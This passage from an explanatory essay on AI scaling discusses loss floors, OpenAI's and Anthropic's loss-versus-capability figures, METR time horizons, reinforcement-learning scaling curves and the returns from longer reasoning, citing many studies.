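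To explain why an ability to track cups should help a model predict web pages, Merrill and colleagues build on an earlier theory in which predicting text consists of a huge number of small tasks, some much more common than others. In this theory, a model learns the tasks one at a time, roughly in order of frequency, and its error falls in many small steps that together look like a smooth curve. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in over 110 training runs, in which models learned different tokens at different times.

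Merrill and colleagues add that an architecture can express only some of these tasks compactly. A model might still learn the others by memorizing the common cases, but this would take more data and perhaps more parameters. The effect on the floor depends on how well memorizing works. Suppose the loss on a token is 4 before the model learns the relevant task and 2 afterwards, and the architecture cannot express 10% of tasks compactly. If memorizing eventually reduces the loss on those tasks to 2 as well, the floor is 2 for every architecture. If memorizing only reduces it to 3, the floor is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1, and a more expressive architecture would have a lower floor.

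The second case would be an architectural ceiling on prediction, though perhaps a very mild one. The measurements fit the first case better, since the designs differed clearly only in B. So a limit on expressivity can make progress harder without determining where it ends. This makes it harder to separate what an architecture can compute from what added compute achieves. A developer who switches to a hybrid gains from a better method, even though the gain appears as a better scaling law.

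However, expressivity may not be the reason for the hybrid's advantage. Merrill and colleagues also tried a version of Gated DeltaNet without a feature that helps it track swaps. Researchers believe this version is less expressive. It did much worse on the artificial tracking tasks but scaled about as well on ordinary text.

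## How prediction error relates to capability

If a scaling law has a floor, extra compute can't lower a model's loss below it. Capability doesn't have to level off too, because a tiny reduction in error can make a big difference to what a model can do.

### Small errors and long tasks

Suppose a single wrong step ruins a task, as in the Tower of Hanoi, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Its loss on each step is −ln p, and the longest task it completes half the time is (ln 2)/loss ≈ 0.69/loss steps long.

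| Chance of getting each step right | Loss per step | Longest task completed half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 0.0202 | 34 steps |
| 99.5% | 0.0050 | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 6,931 steps |

The loss falls by 0.015, then 0.004, then 0.0009, and can never go below zero, while the length of the task rises without limit.

This holds only if the error floor for those steps is zero. If a model got one step in a thousand wrong however large it was, it would still fail about half of all 693-step tasks. The floor for text as a whole doesn't show whether the floor for these steps is zero, because much of that overall floor comes from tokens that nobody could predict. Real models can also correct mistakes, which lets them finish longer tasks than the table implies.

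A model can also gain an important ability with little change in its average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from one in 1,000 to nearly one. Its loss on that token falls by 6.9 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.0007. Learning something trivial, such as how a company lays out its code, could reduce the average much more.

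Pretraining alone may still have a limit. As the reducible loss shrinks towards zero, a model behaves more and more like a perfect predictor on ordinary text, and further training on prediction can't improve it beyond that point. But a perfect predictor would be extraordinarily capable. If a document shows a program that takes a week to run, followed by its output, a perfect predictor would predict the output immediately, because the program determines it. No real model could do this for every such program, so the reducible loss of real models would stop falling before it reached zero.

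### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and linked some of them to abilities.

| Loss | Model | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | Making good use of a chain of thought |
| 0.76 | An internal model | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
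| 0.68–0.70 | None yet | Further "transformative capabilities", which he doesn't name |

The test text is OpenAI's own code, which is much more predictable than ordinary writing, so these figures can't be compared with Chinchilla's loss of about 1.97. If they are in nats, GPT-3.5's loss is roughly equivalent to guessing among 2.7 equally likely tokens at each step, and a loss of 0.69 would be equivalent to guessing between two.

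Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted that these abilities would appear at these losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for over two decades, wrote in a comment that Zvi quotes, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

Whether a model can complete a proof depends on how many steps the proof has, how reliable the model is at those particular steps and whether it can recover from mistakes. Average loss on a body of code doesn't measure any of these, which may be why it is so hard to predict from loss whether a model can complete a long task.

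The forecast for 0.68–0.70 is weaker than it looks because it doesn't specify any abilities, so almost any impressive result would seem to confirm it. To test it properly, researchers would need to name the tasks before training the model, then check whether it could do them when it reached the expected loss.

The match between past losses and abilities does not show that one caused the other. Zvi points out that everything about these models tends to improve over time, so any two measures of progress will be correlated. The model at 0.76 also differed from GPT-4 in its later training. Pachocki himself notes that reasoning with a chain of thought greatly increases capability without lowering loss.

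### Whether smaller gains bring larger leaps

Pachocki concedes that OpenAI doesn't know the lowest perplexity a model could reach on its test text. He expects visible progress to slow as models approach that limit, but says that "smaller gains on perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in model intelligence". If he is right, capability could keep improving rapidly even as the loss curve flattens.

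On a modest reading, the claim means only that capability keeps rising while the falls in loss get smaller. Suppose a model gains ten points on some capability scale whenever its reducible loss halves. A fall from 0.16 to 0.08 then adds ten points, and so does a later fall from 0.02 to 0.01. Under the 2024 refit of Chinchilla's law, each halving takes about 49 times as much compute, so capability would rise with the logarithm of compute, slowly but without limit. It would rise faster if each halving added more points than the last, and it would be bounded if the points gained per halving shrank quickly enough.

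OpenAI's figures aren't enough to distinguish these cases. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and by 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model that solved open problems. The second advance may seem more impressive, but it also came with the larger fall in loss. The claim may hold when the loss is closer to its floor, but nobody knows how close the floor is. Even the size of the next fall in loss depends on where the floor is, as two made-up floors show.

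| Step | Fall in loss | Share of reducible loss removed if the floor is 0.30 | Share removed if the floor is 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 to 0.91 | 0.08 | 12% | 24% |
| 0.91 to 0.76 | 0.15 | 25% | 58% |
| 0.76 to 0.69 | 0.07 | 15% | 64% |

By this measure, the next step is smaller than the last one if the floor is 0.30, but larger if the floor is 0.65.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that determining whether AI progress is speeding up or stalling requires a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. No such scale exists for AI capability. Existing measures can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

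### How a capability index works

The most ambitious attempt at a common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it uses item response theory, a method for comparing people who have sat different exams. In its usual form, the expected score is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

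where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50%.

The method can compare models that took different tests, as long as another model took both. For example, suppose that a is 1 for both an easy and a hard test, and that model A scores 90% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. A's ability is then 2.2 units above the difficulty of the easy test and 1.4 units below that of the hard test, so the tests are 3.6 units apart. If model B scores 50% on the hard test, its ability equals that test's difficulty, and the formula predicts that B would score 97% on the easy test.

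The numbers are conventions. Epoch AI anchors the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, a fixed score of 130. The scale has no maximum, and the best score so far is 173. But the index's reliability is limited by the tests it uses. By the time Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, which made its score more uncertain.

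### Anthropic's reply

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and the lead author of the 2020 scaling law, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the loss curves of Anthropic's own models and compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the index. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, reports these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
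| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Capability improved even when loss barely changed. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, which can raise capability without changing pretraining loss.

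Lower loss also didn't guarantee higher capability, since GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. However, GPT-4.5 hadn't had the kind of training that turned a model like GPT-4o into o3. A fairer comparison is with GPT-4o, which wasn't a reasoning model either, and GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than it did. The figures are consistent with pretraining and later training both adding to capability, so that a model with more of one can score lower than a model with more of the other.

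Epoch AI's separate scores are close to Anthropic's, though this is only a partial check because the two indices share a method. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* page lists 133 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (which people call 3.6), 141 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 141 for o1. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is 124 to 131, so the three-point difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 could be noise. The 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 is almost certainly too large to be noise.

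Because models with the same loss can differ in capability as much as they do in Kaplan's comparison, a floor on loss caps capability only if there is also a limit on what later training can add. The scaling laws for loss don't establish such a limit. But the comparison doesn't support unlimited gains from scaling either, because the improvement at equal loss came from a change of method.

OpenAI's longer history shows the same thing. Zvi observes that its pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. Loss began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3, but scale alone doesn't explain that fall. Pachocki credits long-term investment in research and compute, with a smaller contribution from AI doing some of the research. Kaplan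 says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

### Problems with comparing losses

A model's loss per token depends on its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 225 nats. Its loss per token is 0.90 nats if the tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens, but 1.00 nats if the tokenizer splits it into 225 longer tokens, even though the model predicts the file equally well in both cases.

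OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi reports a concern that its graph may not correct for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens. Without a correction, the graph would understate how much prediction improved after GPT-4. That would weaken the evidence that loss was flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 but wouldn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which share a tokenizer.

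Different companies also use different test text. Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test text, and reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to the loss for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the two figures are comparable. Suleyman suggests that other companies may need to report bits per byte, which measures the loss over a fixed amount of text instead of per token. This solves the tokenizer problem, but companies would still need to agree on the text.

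The choice of text used to measure loss matters even when comparing models from one company. Pachocki admits that loss on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. A later model could have a lower loss on code simply because its training data contained more code.

OpenAI also says that the set of text it held out of training is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's long flat stretch and sudden drop may be an artifact of the measurement. Zvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible. If Ord is right, that would mainly cast doubt on the apparent acceleration in 2026. Kaplan's Claude figures would stand, because they come from another company's measurements.

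### Why test scores level off

People who say that progress has stalled often point to test scores, but a score out of 100 has to level off if models keep improving. The formula behind the capability index shows how. With a equal to 1, suppose that a model's ability rises in equal steps:

| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score |
| --- | --- |
| −4 | 2% |
| −2 | 12% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |
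| 6 | 99.8% |

The step from −2 to 0 adds 38 points, while the step from 4 to 6 adds less than 2 because there are few questions left on the test that the model can't answer. Someone who saw only the last three scores could wrongly conclude that the model was approaching a limit.

Mistakes in a test can make scores level off even earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would be suspicious. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, helped create a harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam. The best score on it rose from 13.4% at launch to 44.7% by April 2026.

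Researchers call a test "saturated" when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Replacing the test lets researchers tell models apart again, but makes it harder to measure progress over the long run. They can't directly compare a rise from 13% to 45% on the new exam with a rise from 44% to 86% on the old one.

### Measuring by task length

To compare AI models released over many years, the nonprofit METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

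1. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length.
2. It runs each AI model on every task six times.
3. It fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape as above, that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length.
4. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's time horizon.

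A two-hour horizon means that METR expects the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself usually finishes much faster.

Lee gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. He puts Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2. So the horizon of OpenAI's models grew about 90-fold, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to around 6 hours for GPT-5.2, while the company's published pretraining loss barely moved.

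Time horizons have no maximum, so they don't level off as percentages do. But METR can measure a model's horizon only if its suite includes tasks that the model fails. If a model solved everything, a horizon of 50 hours and one of 5,000 hours would fit the results about equally well. The hardest tasks took people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of them, so METR's range for the model's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the first estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

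METR had already enlarged its task suite in January 2026, but in February it reported that the new version was nearly saturated too. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to add. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, and few experienced programmers could take that much time off.

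METR fits an exponential trend to its horizons over time and doesn't try a curve that levels off. It says that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that small differences early in such a curve would imply very different ceilings. The same problem made the bounded and unbounded curves at the start impossible to tell apart.

### What a longer horizon means

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose fairly steadily with each doubling of length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The jump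 from GPT-4's time horizon of 4 minutes to o1's 40 lies mostly within the 2-to-30-minute range, so it was probably a smaller improvement than it looked. The later rise to several hours lies outside that range, so it can't be discounted for the same reason.

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that models still have plenty of room to improve on METR's suite at 80% or 95%. He is right that a 50% horizon doesn't show that a model is reliable. Horizons at 80% are much shorter, but METR finds that they grow at a very similar rate.

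In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the people who did the tasks were few and unrepresentative, and that the tasks were artificial. The first problem might not affect the trend much. If these people all took three times as long as a typical expert, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. The artificial tasks are a more serious problem, because models might be improving faster on tidy, self-contained tasks than on ordinary work.

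There is some evidence that they are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) compared horizons projected from the Epoch index with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. At 80% success, the projected horizon was 33 times the one OpenAI measured, and the gap had widened between June and October 2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on its index.

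### The latest measurements

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives both of its main conclusions in its title. METR added much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

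The exact rate is less certain. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot, while Lee used six or seven months in April. Over a year, the horizon would grow eightfold if it doubled every four months and a little over threefold if it doubled every seven.

Anthropic's index provides similar evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). Lewis's objection applies here too, since a one-point gain at the top of the index may not represent the same improvement as a one-point gain lower down. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general plateau.

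The models did much worse at tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress is therefore uneven, but a complete failure is weak evidence of how far away success is, as the early scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Measured acceleration has mostly come in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that computers can easily check answers in these areas and that developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning there.

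## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers can also use compute after pretraining, both to train the model further with reinforcement learning (RL) and to let it reason longer each time it answers a question. Each method has its own scaling curve, and both can raise capability while pretraining loss stays the same, as they did between GPT-4o and o3.

### A curve for reinforcement learning

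*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) measured how a model's share of correct answers grows with RL compute. The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is a chip used to train AI models), and the longest run used 100,000.

Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems that Khatri and colleagues had kept out of training. They fitted the average pass rate, R, with the formula

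R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and C is the compute spent on RL.
- A is the asymptote, the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit.
- C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B is the steepness. In the standard run B was 1.92, so the model would make 79% of its gain by twice the midpoint and 99% by ten times the midpoint.

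This is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

A power law fitted to the same 50,000 hours predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%, but leaving out a few thousand more hours at the start lowered its prediction to 74%. The sigmoid predicted 64.5% with or without those hours, and the actual pass rate levelled off near 65%.

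Khatri and colleagues then combined the best training choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and varied it.

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness | Asymptote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard ScaleRL | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers (up to 32,000 tokens) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

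Repeated runs suggest a margin of error of about 0.02 on the asymptote. Longer answers and larger batches both slowed the model's improvement at first but eventually led to better performance. At 25,000 GPU-hours, the standard run would have made 99% of its eventual gain and the run with longer answers only 82%, so a developer who stopped early could easily pick the worse recipe.

Two changes to the basic method also raised the asymptote. One was a better formula for turning rewards into parameter changes. The other was more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, which was needed because the software that generated the answers and the software that trained on them computed slightly different probabilities for the same token. The added precision raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. Other choices, such as how to average the error over answers or when to drop easy problems, mainly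 changed how fast the model approached its asymptote.

The improvements' effects are not additive. When Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from the finished recipe, the asymptote hardly changed. Even the numerical fix, which had raised the asymptote by 0.09 on the basic method, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place.

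### Why the asymptote isn't an architectural ceiling

The runs with asymptotes of 0.52, 0.61 and 0.645 all trained the same model. Rounding error limited the first run to 52%, but someone who had seen only that run could have concluded that transformers of this size can't do better. An asymptote is the score that one recipe approaches with a particular starting model, set of problems and limit on answer length. The architecture's ceiling, if it has one, must be at least as high as the best recipe's asymptote, and nobody has tried every recipe.

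The sigmoid also has a ceiling because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) instead used a score with no upper limit. They trained small game-playing networks, not language models, and compared each pair of trained agents on the same set of levels. The agent with the higher score on a level won, and these wins and losses determined each agent's Elo rating, as in chess. The best rating rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. In the game Craftax, it rose by 224 points for every tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, this means that the best agent with ten times the compute would win about 78% of its contests against the best agent with the original amount. The fits held up when extrapolated to 10 to 100 times the compute, but Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has a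 scaling law.

Researchers can't locate an asymptote from short runs. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess-playing language models with up to a billion parameters. Most of their RL runs ended long before the curve began to bend, so they fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute.

### New abilities or greater reliability

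Many researchers think RL only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. If so, pretraining would set the limit on a model's abilities, and more RL could only bring the model closer to it.

The best-known evidence comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with the same models after RL, and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct, a measure called pass@k. The RL models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

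For example, suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the RL model solves only A.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems that the base model had solved, and 24 of 25 had at least one sound solution. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. They limited their conclusion to current RL methods.

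A plausible reason for such a limit is that when every attempt at a problem fails, every attempt gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard RL therefore gets no signal from the problems that most need new reasoning.

The main reply was ProRL, a 2025 study that trained for longer. According to Khatri and colleagues, it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps of RL on a mixture of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours, and reported solution strategies that the base model could not reach.

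Small studies since then have supported both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 problems that a model got right only after RL. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and its RL version solved 19, which persuaded the developers to cancel a longer run. The developers hadn't tried ProRL's recipe. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that starting a Qwen3 base model's answer with a cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from RL.

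The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a transformer on rules for rewriting strings of letters, one rule at a time. They then used RL to train it to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. The hard problems needed more single steps than would fit, so the model had to find shortcuts. For example, the rules "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a" can be combined into one step, "bae becomes a". The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts, while the RL model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

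Because Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the rules, they could check that the shortcuts were valid. They also trained a copy of the model to imitate its own successful answers. It improved faster at first but then levelled off, because it also learned the invalid steps in some of those answers. RL can discourage such steps because it compares successes with failures on the same problem. RL also had successes to learn from at the start, since 60% of the training problems were short enough to solve without shortcuts. It produced a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logic circuits.

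Results on ordinary tasks are mixed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) mostly found the same pattern as Yue and colleagues, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. RL also reduced the average number of strategies the model used per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet about 13% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers is a small sample, so the base model may also use some of those strategies, but rarely.

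In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that the answer depends on the task. They trained a model to use a search tool and gave it 64 attempts at each problem. On 100 questions that needed two searches in sequence, the trained model solved five that it had failed before training and failed one that it had solved. On 100 mathematics problems, which weren't part of the training, it gained three and lost three. The difference is suggestive but very small. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time.

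Part of the dispute is about what "new" means. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so a base model with unlimited attempts would eventually write any solution. A solution can therefore only be new in the sense that the base model would not reach it within some number of attempts. As with the Tower of Hanoi, greater reliability on single steps can also make a model able to complete long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a 20-step task about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If RL raises its accuracy per step to 95%, without teaching it any new kind of step, it completes the task in 36% of attempts.

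RL seems to work best where the model already succeeds occasionally, or where easier problems lead up to the hard ones, but the evidence doesn't support a fixed limit set by the base model. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that RL mostly strengthened good moves the model already preferred on easy puzzles. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

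### Why longer reasoning gives logarithmic returns

The simplest way to use more compute on a question is to try it many times and keep an answer that passes a check. Suppose a test has 300 problems. A model solves 100 of them once in every 10 attempts, another 100 once in every 100, and the rest once in every 1,000. Each attempt costs one cent.

| Attempts per problem | Cost per problem | Problems solved | Cost of each extra point |
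| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $0.10 | 25% | – |
| 100 | $1 | 58% | $0.03 |
| 1,000 | $10 | 88% | $0.30 |
| 10,000 | $100 | 100% | $7 |

In the middle of the table, each tenfold increase in cost adds about 30 points. The problems' difficulty spans several powers of ten, so each tenfold increase makes roughly as many new problems solvable as the last. The curve flattens at the end because few unsolved problems remain.

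A longer chain of thought is less crude than repeated guessing, since the model can build on what it has already written, but scores on many tests follow a similar curve. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates that 100 times more inference compute typically raises a reasoning model's score from about 20% to 80%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that graphs with a logarithmic cost axis can make such gains look better than they are, and that a straight line on them doesn't distinguish careful reasoning from brute force. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI test, its most expensive setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person.

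The point where extra thinking stops helping depends on the model and the task. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of open models levelled off below 10^16 FLOP per question on easier mathematics tests and at much higher compute on harder ones. Beyond that point, more thinking couldn't make up for what the model lacked.

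### How much of the gain came from longer reasoning

Ord tried to separate the two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the length of its answers and read off what it would score at the base model's length. He credited RL with the difference between that score and the base model's, and longer reasoning with the rest of the gain.

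| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The distinction matters for cost because a developer pays for training once but for longer reasoning at every use, and the best results on MATH required answers up to 30 times as long. However, the shares don't show how much RL contributed, because RL taught the model to make good use of a long answer.

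Ord acknowledges that the estimate also covers only one pair of models and that the straight trend line can't be right near 0% or 100%. He says the more important comparison would be between successive reasoning models, for which outsiders lack the data.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection. Models now take on longer tasks, and longer tasks need more tokens, just as they need more hours from a person. Suppose one model does a job for $2 that a person would do for $50, and its successor does a $500 job for $20. The successor uses ten times the compute, but both cost 4% of what a person would charge, so this kind of progress can continue without making AI too expensive to use. If the successor needed $200 for the $500 job, its cost would have risen to 40% of the human price, and another such increase would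 make it more expensive than a person.

Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the cheaper kind, but its graphs use invented data. The objection also doesn't affect Ord's three percentages, because he compared models on the same questions. But it weakens the inference from those percentages to recent progress in general, much of which has been on longer tasks. Developers can train a new model on an older model's best long answers, which may let it reach the same results with less thinking. Some of the cost of longer reasoning would then be temporary.

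Ord is also pessimistic about RL itself. From OpenAI's graphs for o1 and o3, Ord estimated that raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times more RL compute, compared with 100 times more inference compute. Early RL scaling added little to total training compute because RL started as such a small share of it. If RL takes up 1% of training compute, using ten times more RL raises the total by only about 9%. Once RL matches pretraining, using ten times more multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that RL could grow perhaps another tenfold before further scaling greatly increased total training compute.

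His cost arithmetic is sound, but the exchange rate between RL and inference is much less certain. It comes mainly from one company's graphs, and the o1 graphs had no numbers on the compute axis. It also reflects the training recipes of the time, and Khatri and colleagues showed how much a recipe can change the curve.

### When one curve flattens and another rises

One source of gains can replace another, as OpenAI's recent history shows. RL and longer reasoning improved its models during a long period when its pretraining loss stayed flat. It would have been wrong to infer from the rising capability that larger pretraining runs were still producing gains, or from the flat loss that progress had ended.

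The curves also affect one another. Shen and colleagues found that models with more pretraining started RL at a higher level and improved faster during it. As total compute grew, the best share to use for RL also grew, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. The benefit of more pretraining may therefore appear as a steeper RL curve, and the benefit of more RL may appear as gains from longer chains of thought that didn't help before.

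The total can therefore keep rising even if one of these curves has gone flat. Khatri and colleagues could trace the RL curve because they increased only RL compute, which companies rarely do between model releases.

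## Better algorithms and AI-assisted research

A company usually adds compute and improves its methods at the same time, so a more capable model shows only that the combination works. Premise 2 is true only if more compute is enough by itself.

Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress had sped up on three of the four capability measures it examined, and that reasoning models, which are trained in a new way, were driving the acceleration.

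### Frontier models on less compute

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in December 2026 that these included models that advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to ITHome. Suleyman puts the most advanced models above 10^26 FLOP, so some of the best models seem to have used less training compute than their rivals. McCandlish said that compute tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders expect, and credited better algorithms with much of the recent gain.

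The disclosure gives only an upper limit on training compute. "Less than 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25 or a tenth of that, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how fast its training runs grew during the year. A model just under the limit may still have used several times as much compute as its predecessor. The figure also covers only the training of each model, not the compute a company uses for experiments.

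Some laws apply only to models above a compute threshold, and McCandlish was arguing that the threshold should be lowered to 10^25 FLOP. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, so the disclosure wasn't obviously self-serving.

### Dividing progress between compute and methods

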